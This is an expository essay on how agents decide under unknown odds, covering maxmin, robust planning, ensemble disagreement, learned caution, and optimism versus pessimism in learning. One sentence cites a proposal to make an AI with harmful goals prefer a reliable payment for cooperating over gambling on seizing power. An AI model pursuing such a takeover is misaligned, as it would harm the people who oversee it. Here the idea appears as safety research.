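The player prefers betting on black to betting on red, but prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Suppose they can take "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" after hearing whether the ball is yellow. They plan to choose "red or yellow", so they pay. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the player updates each prior in the set, and the chance of black now lies between one third and 1, while the chance of red lies between 0 and two thirds. Black has the better worst case, so they switch to "black or yellow". Whatever the ball's colour, they get the same payoff as from the free bet, minus the fee.

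A player who foresees the switch will want to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Learning it would leave them with a bet they now value at 3.33, instead of the one they could otherwise keep and value at 6.67, so they would pay up to 3.33 not to find out.

The player could instead bind themselves to the original plan, but then money already spent affects their choices. Suppose they bet on black or red and can pay extra to win on yellow as well. At a price of 3 they pay and plan to bet on red, and at a price of 4 they decline and bet on black. Once they know that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in what they paid earlier. Eran Hanany and Klibanoff propose discarding any prior that would upset the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the player's beliefs about the urn then depend on their plan as well as on what they have seen.

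Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they are applying a habit that works elsewhere. Assuming the worst is sensible when the person offering a bet may have arranged the odds, but it is a mistake in a fair experiment, where nobody can tamper with the urn. On this view, ambiguity aversion is reasonable for a system facing an adversary but much less so for one facing bad weather.

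One argument that ambiguity aversion can be rational is that people sometimes have no good basis for their priors. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine an official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official could satisfy every axiom by making up probabilities, but would then have to defend the decision to bereaved parents. A government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons faces the same problem. If a 90% probability that the country is building them favours war and a 20% probability favours peace, the government can't justify an attack with a 90% figure it made up.

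Gilboa and colleagues add that consistency is a weak test of belief. Someone who stays certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, breaks none of Savage's axioms. They see following a default and planning for the worst case (maxmin) as two common ways to decide without grounds for a prior. They accept that maxmin breaks the sure-thing principle, but they think there may be no perfectly rational choice in such cases, only a compromise between being consistent and being able to justify one's beliefs.

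That does not answer the criticisms about time and information. But Bayesians also cannot explain where a good prior comes from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledged in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methodology does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

The Bayesian objection is strongest for an agent that makes many linked decisions and learns between them. An AI system that updates its set of models and replans at every step is in the same position as the player who pays the fee. The objection matters much less for a single irreversible decision, because the agent cannot change course later. The argument of Gilboa and colleagues is strongest for such decisions, provided that different plausible priors lead to different actions. If they all lead to the same action, the dispute does not affect the choice.

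Even where a prior would be arbitrary, maxmin isn't necessarily the right replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vaccine would cause between 0 and 50 deaths per million babies, and that the virus would otherwise cause between 30 and 40. Maxmin compares the worst cases, 50 and 40, and rejects the vaccine, though the vaccine is better across most of the range. Savage himself proposed a different rule in 1951, minimax regret, which compares how much worse each option could turn out than its alternative. Vaccinating could cause at most 20 extra deaths per million and not vaccinating could cause 40, so this rule accepts the vaccine. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories had failed to justify Ellsberg's choices, but argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim for robustness, which is different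 from avoiding ambiguity.

### Planning with a set of models

Engineers apply maxmin to sequences of decisions with a robust Markov decision process. It replaces exact probabilities with an uncertainty set, often a range for each probability, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst model in the set.

Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first state is the goal, the worst chance of reaching it is 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the second is at most 0.4. An optimistic planner would use the best chance, 0.8. Reinforcement learning often uses such optimism to encourage exploration.

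For longer tasks, the planner works backwards. If V(s) is the worst-case value of being in state s, then

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′) }.

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At each step the opponent picks the worst probabilities the set allows, and the agent picks the action that does best against them. Computers can solve this problem efficiently if the sets are convex and the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. The independence condition is called rectangularity.

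Rectangularity also prevents the urn player's reversals. In the 120-ball urn, the chance that the ball is not yellow lies between one third and 1. If it isn't yellow, the chance that it is black also lies between one third and 1. When the two can vary independently, the opponent can rule out yellow and then make black certain. The value of "red or yellow" drops from 6.67 to 0, while that of "black or yellow" stays at 3.33. The player now prefers "black or yellow" from start to finish and has no reason to refuse information. But this consistency depends on allowing for an urn full of black balls, even though the player knows that exactly one third are black.

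In a longer task, this extra pessimism adds up. Imagine a delivery robot that earns 10 for crossing ten stretches of icy pavement. If it slips on any of them, the trip ends at a cost of 20, and if it stays in the depot it earns 0. The true chance of slipping is 1% per stretch, so setting out is worth 7.13 on average. The robot doesn't know this and plans for the worst that its model allows:

| Chance of slipping that the model allows | Worst-case value of setting out | Decision |
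|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% on every stretch | +4.51 | Go |
| Up to 10% on every stretch | −9.54 | Stay |
| Up to 10% on one stretch, 1% on the rest | +4.66 | Go |

The robot freezes under the second model, giving up 7.13 per trip to guard against ten bad stretches in a row. It makes the trip if only one stretch can be that bad. A rectangular set cannot express that limit, because the limit would link the probabilities of different stretches. Chow and colleagues expressed such a limit by giving their opponent a budget.

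More data would narrow the ranges. The robot will set out once it can rule out a slipping rate above about 4%, which takes 74 crossings without a slip at the usual 95% confidence limit. But an overly wide set can keep the robot in the depot, where it can't collect that data.

A designer can also list several complete models instead of ranges. Badings and colleagues note that these models need not agree on which outcomes are possible. Risk aversion gives no protection against an outcome that has zero probability in the model being used, but a plan based on several models can account for that outcome, though only if at least one of them includes it.

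### How a machine can notice that it does not know

The player in the urn game knows that the odds are unknown, but a neural network produces a number for any input, so it needs a separate signal to show when that number has no basis.

A common signal of ambiguity is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The shared data lead the models to similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, where the starting points have more influence. Grau-Moya and colleagues use an ensemble as an ambiguity-sensitive agent's set of models and train a further policy to respond to the disagreement. Learning turns ambiguity into risk in their system because the models' answers become more alike with more data.

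The average of the members' answers is not enough. If two models each give a coin a 50% chance of heads, they agree that the outcome is random. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is again 50%, but the models disagree completely. The usual measure of disagreement subtracts the average uncertainty of the members from the uncertainty of their average:

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

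H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The measure is 0 for the first pair and 1 bit for the second. Grau-Moya and colleagues also mention agents that switch to a fallback when the set of plausible models is too large. Such an agent might not switch when given the second pair, because only two models are left. This is a practical consequence of the conflict between definitions of epistemic uncertainty that *Position* described in 2025.

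An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. Suppose member i estimates a value as x + b + e_i, where x is the truth, b is an error common to all members and e_i is the member's individual error. The spread between members depends only on the e_i. Adding members averages out the individual errors but does not reduce b. Five networks trained only on streets with working traffic lights might all treat a dark signal as no signal and rate driving on as safe. Maxmin does not protect against a shared error. If every member values a box at +0.4 and its true value is −1, the worst case in the set is still +0.4, and an ambiguity-averse agent takes the box.

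The ensemble's members are likely to share errors because they usually have the same training data, network design and objective. Grau-Moya and colleagues rely on the members having enough capacity and sufficiently different starting points to make different predictions on new inputs. But different starting points don't correct for a gap in the data that leads every network to the same wrong conclusion.

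Another approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data and raise an alarm beyond some distance. This can catch errors that all the models in an ensemble share, because it doesn't depend on the models disagreeing. But it is hard to choose what to measure. Distance in raw pixels would make a familiar street look new after a change of light. Distance in a network's learned features leaves out whatever the network learned to ignore, which may include the one detail that matters. An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. A car in an unusual colour, for example, is no reason to stop.

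Evidential deep learning trains a single network to estimate how much evidence there is for each possible answer. In the usual version, with K possible answers and total evidence E, the uncertainty is K / (K + E). If there are two possible answers and the network finds no evidence for either, the uncertainty is 1. If it finds 9 units of evidence for each, the chances are still even but the uncertainty is 0.1, so the score distinguishes ignorance from a known even chance. However, the evidence estimate can be wrong for an unfamiliar input, like any other output of a trained network.

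DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an undated summary from a British and American defence research programme, reports that evidential networks can detect inputs unlike their training data, and that accuracy rises when they defer the most uncertain cases. The tests used simulated and academic data, and DAIS gives no detection rates and acknowledges that the method still needs evaluation on military data. The rise in accuracy is also a modest result, because it means that the cases the networks kept were easier than average but does not show how many they deferred or how many confident mistakes remained among those they kept.

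Because truly new situations are rare, a detector can catch most of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is new, and a detector catches 95% of new scenes but raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it will catch 95 of the 100 new ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would often stop needlessly in ordinary traffic.

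New situations also tend to occur together, as they did for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Each request for confirmation may have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar junction, but the fallback could not handle so many requests at once.

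## How an agent can learn caution or boldness from experience

Under maxmin and the other rules for unknown odds, the designer decides how pessimistic an agent should be. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead make the agent's pessimism depend on its training history. They compare this to a person who drives more carefully after a cycling accident, or gambles more after winning the lottery several times.

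### Why ordinary meta-learning produces neutral agents

The starting point was memory-based meta-learning, in which the agent is a neural network with a memory. At the start of each episode, a program draws a short task at random, such as a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The agent plays a fixed number of rounds and remembers the results. Then the program wipes the agent's memory and draws another task. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average payoff across all the tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the agent can adapt to a new pair of machines only through its memory.

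The weights that earn the most on average make the agent behave like an ideal Bayesian. Suppose each machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After s payouts and f failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance of another payout as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

A machine that has paid out three times in four tries therefore has a 67% chance of paying out next time. Nobody programs this formula into the network, but acting on a worse estimate would reduce its total payoff over many episodes.

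Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks with known best solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. The networks' memories also held much the same information as the ideal agent's running counts of payouts and failures. These tasks were all small enough to solve exactly, so it is less certain that large networks get as close to the ideal on complicated tasks.

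An ideal Bayesian agent maximises its average payoff under a single prior, so agents trained this way are neutral to risk and ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues kept the learning algorithm the same and altered the experience the agent learns from to change these attitudes.

### An environment that works for or against the agent

For risk, they made the training environment respond to the agent's own expectations. In the marble game, each round of training works like this:

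1. The agent chooses a box.
2. The program draws ten candidate marbles from that box using the true odds.
3. The program checks how highly the agent currently values each candidate.
4. It picks one candidate at random, with chances proportional to exp(β × value), and the agent learns from that marble as if it were an ordinary draw.

With a negative β, the agent gets worse marbles on average than random draws would give it, so it learns to value mixed boxes below their true average. A box of identical marbles keeps its true value because the program's choice of marble makes no difference. The agent therefore becomes wary of spread, not of boxes in general. With a positive β, it gets better marbles than random draws would give it and learns to prefer mixed boxes. The values it learns approximate the reweighted average, which is closely related to entropic risk.

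An earlier version of the method always took the best or worst candidate, but its behaviour was too extreme even with two candidates. The softer version lets a designer make the behaviour less extreme by moving β closer to 0, though it is not milder at every setting. In case (b), the worse of two draws is red 75% of the time, while ten candidates at β = −1 give red about 86% of the time.

In the first experiment, the agents could see the contents of both boxes. During training, the left box held ten marbles of a single colour and the right box held a random mixture. In the test, the left box always held only white marbles, so its reward was always 0, and the right box went through all 66 possible mixtures of white, green and red. Five agents trained from different random starting points each faced every mixture in 100 orderings, giving 33,000 decisions for each value of β. The orderings were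 varied because the order in which the marbles are listed can affect a network's choice.

If the reweighting were exact, an agent would choose the right box whenever it held more than exp(−2β) green marbles for each red one:

| β | Green marbles needed per red marble | Mixtures preferred to a sure 0, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | More than 7.4 | 12 |
| −0.5 | More than 2.7 | 20 |
| 0 | More than 1 | 30 |
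| +0.5 | More than 0.37 | 45 |
| +1 | More than 0.14 | 53 |

At β = −1, such an agent would turn down a box with seven green marbles, two white and one red, even though it pays +0.6 on average. The trained agents followed the same general pattern, taking the sure 0 most of the time at β = −1 and becoming bolder as β rose, especially with boxes whose payoffs varied most. At β = 0 they were close to neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the deviation from neutrality comes from random variation in training or from reinforcement learning's known tendency to overestimate values.

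In the second experiment, the agents did not know what the boxes contained and had 20 draws to find out. Agents with β at or below 0 always began with the left box, which makes sense because a single draw from it reveals what every other marble in it is worth. Their choices changed little after about the eighth draw, and a higher β again made agents choose the right box more often.

An agent trained this way still maximises its expected payoff, but it has learned to expect bad luck rather than to dislike spread. The difference matters when the agent has to discover the odds for itself. In training, a box that produced as many greens as reds paid 0 on average, so an agent that drew often enough from a fair box should stop valuing it below 0, whereas a mean-variance agent would continue to do so however many draws it saw. The experiment can't show whether the learned caution fades like this,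 because episodes were short and the most cautious agents mostly stayed with the left box, where they gathered no evidence about the right one. If it does fade, experience could correct excessive caution, but a run of good luck could also reduce caution that the designer wanted to keep.

### Learning from earlier surprises

To study ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 agents on boxes of white, green and red marbles, then stopped training it. A separate network, the top-level policy, chooses between the boxes. It receives the mean and standard deviation of the 20 agents' value estimates for each box and a memory of its own choices and payoffs, but no direct information about the marbles.

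The top-level policy trains on boxes that also contain blue marbles. The ensemble was not trained on blue marbles, so its members disagree about them. The experiment tested blue-marble payoffs of −1, 0, +1 and +2. At −1, choosing a box that the members disagree about tends to lead to losses, so the policy learns to avoid such boxes. At +1 or +2, it learns to choose such boxes.

The test replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which neither the ensemble nor the top-level policy had seen. When the contents were visible, the ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles, while its mean estimate still reflected the numbers of green and red ones. As the number of yellow marbles increased, agents that had lost money on blue marbles took the sure 0 more often, and agents that had gained from them took it less often. A fourth experiment, in which the agents had to learn the contents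 over 20 draws, showed the same pattern, except that every agent began with the left box.

The fifth experiment tested the method in a small grid world. At the start of each episode, 20 marbles were scattered randomly around a room, and the agent had 80 steps in which it could collect or avoid them. It could see two tiles in every direction. The ensemble trained on green marbles worth +1 and red ones worth −1. The top-level policy also encountered blue marbles, which were worth +1 for some agents and −1 for others. The test added gray marbles, which were new to the whole system, and its results are averages over 200 random layouts.

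Agents with good experience of blue marbles collected more of the unknown gray ones than agents with bad experience. The cautious agents were also slightly worse at collecting the known green marbles, because avoiding both red and gray ones made some green ones harder to reach. Boldness may have had a drawback too, since The Decoder reports that the bold agents picked up more red marbles. The Decoder also calls the difference in green marbles significant, which is stronger than the paper's wording.

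The number of gray marbles an agent collected shows its attitude, but whether that attitude was right depends on what a gray marble was worth.

### When the next surprise is different

The top-level policy learns what rewards have followed disagreement within the ensemble, and acts as if the pattern will continue. An agent that became cautious because blue marbles gave a reward of −1 will also avoid yellow marbles, even if they give +1. The training in these experiments doesn't prevent this mistake, because each agent trained on only one new colour, with one fixed reward. If the only new things a self-driving car has met are unusual paint jobs, it might learn to keep driving when something looks new, and then do the same at its first flooded underpass.

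The learned attitude also differs from maxmin. A maxmin agent avoids yellow marbles as long as one of its models gives them a bad enough payoff, whatever happened with blue ones. The top-level policy maximises its average payoff, and has in effect learned a prior about surprises. A prior for unfamiliar situations could therefore come from past surprises, but its quality depends on the sample. If half of the new colours in training had paid +1 and half −1, the average would be 0, and for a policy whose only input was the amount of disagreement, training would favour neither caution nor boldness.

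To treat different kinds of surprise differently, the policy would need to see more of the situation. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that this could defeat the purpose of the ensemble. A policy that can see the marbles could learn that blue is bad and ignore the ensemble's disagreement. It would do just as well in training but have nothing to guide it when a yellow marble appeared. The marble experiments therefore gave the policy only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates, which reveal little about the colours. The grid-world policy received each ensemble member's estimate, which can reveal more. The researchers left this problem to future work.

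The paper therefore falls short of one of its aims. It presents learned attitudes as a natural explanation of how an agent might be cautious in one context and bold in another, but its cautious and bold agents were trained separately, and no experiment trains a single agent to switch according to context. The experiments also don't measure robustness in deployment, and marble games leave out many of the difficulties of operating on a road or in a hospital. If all the members of an ensemble made the same mistake, the top-level policy would still get no warning.

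### Learning which action is the cautious one

A year earlier, in *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) had taught agents to be cautious without showing them any surprises in training. In their simplest task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns +1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. It can also ask for help, which always earns +0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing.

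An agent doesn't have to be risk-averse to ask for help with the clothing pictures. A random guess among ten digits is right 10% of the time, so guessing gives an average reward of 0.10, less than the 0.25 for asking for help. Yet an ordinary network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures, because it confidently mistook items such as shoes for digits.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly samples N of these networks and improves the policy against the k that give it the lowest value. This approximates CVaR for the worst k/N of the reward models, so 1-of-20 is very pessimistic and 10-of-10 is neutral. The help action gave the same reward for every training image, so the networks predict similar rewards for it even when the image is strange. Predictions for the other actions differ from network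 to network, so a policy optimized against the lowest ones chooses help.

When the algorithm planned for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters, but only 2% of new digits. The letters it tried to name were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". When it planned for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help with only 29% of them, because the worst reward models were then the worst on average across the pictures and may be quite favourable for any single picture. How an engineer defines the worst case can therefore matter as much as the level of pessimism.

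The agents could also learn cautious actions that depended on the situation. In one variant, asking for help was useful only when a signal showed that help was available, and otherwise it carried the largest penalty. When the pessimistic agents saw the signal, they asked for help much more often than the neutral ones. Without it, they chose labels that carried a smaller penalty if wrong.

In a driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but on the road in the test. The neutral policies almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, but only because some of the reward models had generalised from crashes in a ditch to crashes on the road.

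The effect also depended on having enough data. With only 1% of the digits and some noise in the rewards, greater pessimism no longer made the agent more likely to ask for help, because the networks had not yet learned that help was reliable. With 10% of the digits, the effect was even stronger than with all of them. A very inexperienced agent may therefore be unable to identify a cautious action, even though it needs one most.

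The designer still sets k and N, so these agents learn what the cautious action is but not how cautious to be. Grau-Moya and colleagues' top-level policy learns whether to be cautious, but only after experiencing bad surprises. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) lets an agent explore dangerous behaviour in a practice environment and trains a critic to recognise it in later tasks. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) has the agent learn from careful people instead, though its test used a simple grid world where a human entered the degree of care directly.

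The 2021 algorithm would be hard to use in a large system because it keeps a separate entry for every possible situation and has to evaluate the policy exactly under each sampled reward model. It also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about rewards, whereas a driver on snow for the first time also doesn't know how the car will respond to the brakes.

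### Settings and descriptions in language models

Work on larger systems has mostly not relied on a history of good and bad surprises to make a model cautious or bold. Recent research on language models instead gives the model an attitude through a setting or a written description. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on models that decline to answer when unsure, lists meta-learned thresholds for declining as future work.

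Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model to operate at many levels of caution. The user chooses a CVaR level α, and a small network uses it to adjust some of the model's weights. Training varies α and rewards the model for improving the worst α fraction of its possible responses to each prompt. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model performed about as well as models trained for one fixed level. Adjusting the weights also controlled its caution more reliably than stating the level in the prompt.

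This is compatible with Godbout and Durand's advice to train a separate policy for each level of risk, because their difficulty arises over a sequence of decisions, while Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as one decision. Their method also addresses only a narrow kind of risk, which comes from the model's own random choice of words. If a model reliably gives the same confident wrong answer, there is no spread to penalise, so the method penalises the answer only if the reward model recognises it as bad. The user also has to know how much caution a situation needs, because the model does not determine this itself.

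In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) start from a first-person description of a risk-averse character, which includes statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The description also specifies an exponential utility function, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. A copy of the model with this description in its prompt acts as a teacher, and the researchers train the model to respond like this teacher without the prompt. The training situations range from personal finance to charity but exclude the numerical two-option questions used in the main test.

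The target is extremely cautious when the stakes are high. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

| Option | Gain | Loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 86% chance of $28,000 | 14% chance of $70,000 | +$14,280 |
| b | 78% chance of $890,000 | 22% chance of $70,000 | +$678,800 |

The correct answer under the specified utility function is (a), because at this scale almost nothing matters except the chance of the loss. The aim is to make AI safer, though few investors would want an adviser this cautious. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have proposed that an AI with harmful goals would be safer if it preferred a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing far more.

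The attitude carried over to new kinds of question, but unevenly. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best-performing trained versions of two Qwen models chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original question format did so 46% to 57% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since they come from the best of twelve descriptions, and direct training did as well or better on two Gemma models. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended change.

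A language model can also acquire an attitude to risk without being trained to have one. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. It suggests that they may have copied this from human writing or acquired it in alignment training, but could not determine which.

Other evidence suggests that a model's attitude to risk stays fairly stable across tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models by their willingness to take risks in three tasks, and five of them kept nearly the same rank throughout. But the ranking can stay the same even if every model becomes more cautious in a more dangerous task, so this result doesn't rule out that models adjust to context.

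## Seeking uncertainty in order to learn

A risk-neutral agent will sometimes choose an uncertain option over a known one with a higher average reward, because what it learns will improve its later choices. An observer who sees only one such choice can't tell this information-seeking from a taste for gambling, since in both cases the agent gives up a higher average reward for a less certain one.

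### What a trial is worth

Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.6 every round. A new option gives either 1 every round or 0 every round, with equal probability. Its expected reward is 0.5, so trying it once yields 0.1 less on average than the known option, but that single trial reveals whether it always gives 1 or always gives 0.

Over 20 rounds, an agent that stays with the known option collects 12. An agent that tries the new option first collects 20 if it is good. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing in the first round, then returns to the known option and collects 11.4 over the other 19. The average is 15.7, which is 3.7 more than staying with the known option. If a bad result also causes a one-off loss L, the average falls by half of L, so trying the new option is better only if L is below 7.4.

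With n rounds left, the gain without any such loss is 0.2n − 0.3, and the largest L worth risking is twice that. The last column of the table shows the highest known payoff the agent should pass up for one harmless trial, which is n / (n + 1).

| Rounds left | Average gain from one trial | Largest loss worth risking | Known payoff worth passing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | None | 0.50 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
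| 5 | +0.7 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 20 | +3.7 | 7.4 | 0.95 |
| 100 | +19.7 | 39.4 | 0.99 |

With 20 rounds left, a risk-neutral agent should turn down a sure 0.94 to try something that averages 0.50, because what it learns can improve its later choices. What looks like an extreme love of risk therefore disappears by the last round, when no later choices remain. A risk-seeking agent would still accept a lower average reward in order to gamble then, and so would the people who preferred Ellsberg's unknown urn. Hiding the result also distinguishes risk-seeking from information-seeking, because an information-seeking agent has no reason to give up reward for a result it won't see.

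The example favours exploration in one respect, because the agent knows how large L is. With a truly unfamiliar option, the agent often doesn't know how large the possible loss is.

### One error bar with two signs

In most learning problems, a single trial reveals little, and calculating the exact value of another takes too much computation. A common shortcut is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent estimates each option's payoff, adds an error bar that shrinks as it gathers data, and picks the option with the highest total. The pessimistic counterpart, the lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm, subtracts the error bar.

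Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, use the error bar

√( log(K/δ) / 2n ),

where K is the number of options, n is how often the agent has seen this one pay, and δ sets how often the bounds may be wrong. Take two options and δ = 0.05:

| Option | Times seen | Average payoff | Error bar | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
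| Familiar | 100 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 | −0.18 |

The optimist picks the unfamiliar option and the pessimist picks the familiar one. If the unfamiliar option keeps averaging 0.50, the optimist will try it about 30 more times before its optimistic value first drops below the familiar option's. The optimist loses about 3 in payoff over those trials, but they correct its mistake.

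An agent that learns from a fixed record, such as old patient files, has no such correction. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse a penalty for this case that "simply flips the sign" of the exploration bonus. They show that sparse data can mislead a learner by chance. Suppose a record contains three results for each of ten options that succeed half the time. The chance that at least one option succeeded all three times is 74%. An agent that relies on averages would prefer that option to one that succeeded 60% of the time over a thousand trials, and it would get no new data during training to correct the mistake. Subtracting the error bar from each average removes most of the apparent advantage.

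The case for pessimism with fixed data is weaker than this example suggests. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) compares rules by their worst shortfall across all possible problems, and finds that optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are all close to the best achievable. Pessimism does better when the criterion is whether the agent at least matches the people or policy that produced the data. If one option is missing from an otherwise good record, an optimistic agent with a single round to play will pick that option and have no later round in which to use what it learns.

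Whether to add uncertainty to an option's estimated value (UCB) or subtract it (LCB) therefore depends on how long the agent will operate. According to Sentenac and colleagues, UCB's worst-case shortfall from the best option grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while LCB's grows in proportion to that number. When the existing data cover every option equally, UCB does at least as well as LCB however long the agent operates.

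The paper's algorithm switches between UCB and LCB. It sets a floor slightly below the reward that the record guarantees, then tracks a budget, which is the amount by which its reward so far, plus what cautious play would still add, exceeds that floor. It explores when the budget is positive and plays LCB otherwise. The designer chooses how far the floor lies below the guarantee. If the gap is zero, the agent never explores, and if it is large, the agent behaves like UCB.

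Researchers who train language models on human preferences also add uncertainty to the estimated reward in some settings and subtract it in others. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus while the model is still gathering new comparisons. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a single method that is optimistic with new data and pessimistic with fixed data. The practical obstacle is computing the error bar, which is easy for two slot machines but hard for every possible paragraph. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models, and argues that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model is not an adequate substitute.

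### The trap of pure caution

A maxmin agent never tries the new option in the 20-round example. Staying with the known option guarantees 12 and trying the new one guarantees only 11.4. The agent gives up an average gain of 3.7 to avoid a possible loss of 0.6. It also never gathers the evidence that could change its assessment, so it will refuse again in the next 20 rounds, and the next. (Minimax regret, the rule that accepted the vaccine, would try the option, because trying can cost at most 0.6 and not trying can cost 8.)

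LCB has the same problem. In the version that Sentenac and colleagues analyse, an option's lower bound can rise but never fall, and it changes only when the agent picks that option. The agent's first choice therefore keeps the highest lower bound, and the agent picks it in every round, even if another option is better.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too much pessimism can do as much damage as too little, because it keeps a learner from finding good policies. They apply pessimism to the value of a whole plan instead of subtracting a penalty at every step. The delivery robot that planned for ten bad stretches in a row was too pessimistic in a similar way.

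An agent can become too pessimistic just by collecting less data on options that start badly, even if it doesn't dislike uncertainty. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this the hot stove effect and illustrates it with an option whose payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial estimate of +1 then shrinks to about +0.17 on average, while an initial estimate of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Over many learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them are below 0.

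A Bayesian learner allows for sample size, so its beliefs are right on average, but Denrell proves that under standard assumptions most individual Bayesian learners still end up underestimating the uncertain option. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) shows that a decision-maker following the optimal rule for choosing between experimenting and playing safe stops experimenting only after a bad outcome. Even this decision-maker will therefore sometimes abandon a good option after bad luck.

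Control engineers ran into the trap in the 1960s. Suppose a controller wants to bring a deviation x back to 0, and a push of size u changes it by b × u. The controller doesn't know b, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. The push that minimises the expected squared deviation is

u = −x / (1 + s²).

If s is 3, the controller pushes with a tenth of the force it would use if it were sure of b. The effect of a weak push is hard to distinguish from noise, so the controller learns little about b and keeps pushing weakly. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reviews this "turn-off phenomenon". The cautious push is best if only the next step matters, but a controller that plans further ahead will also make some pushes to measure b.

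### Harm that the agent cannot undo

Optimism works because the agent can learn from its mistakes, which assumes that it survives them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour. The usual guarantee is that the average shortfall per round goes to zero, which a surgical robot could meet even if it killed several patients while learning.

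Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster per step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. An agent is safe over a long period only if its total risk stays small, however many steps it takes.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a stronger result about agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing everything, because some rare action might turn out to be better. Over unlimited time, every event that the agent could bring about either happens or becomes impossible for it to cause. If the agent could cause its own destruction, it eventually either does so or becomes so restricted that it no longer can. The definition of optimality doesn't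 rule this out, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if it has no better action available there.

The proof assumes that the agent can't keep getting near-maximal rewards forever, and it concerns a very demanding guarantee over infinite time. A delivery robot with a few known routes doesn't need to be optimal in every computable world. But the result does rule out a general-purpose agent that is both safe while exploring and certain to find the best behaviour everywhere.

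### Curiosity captured by noise

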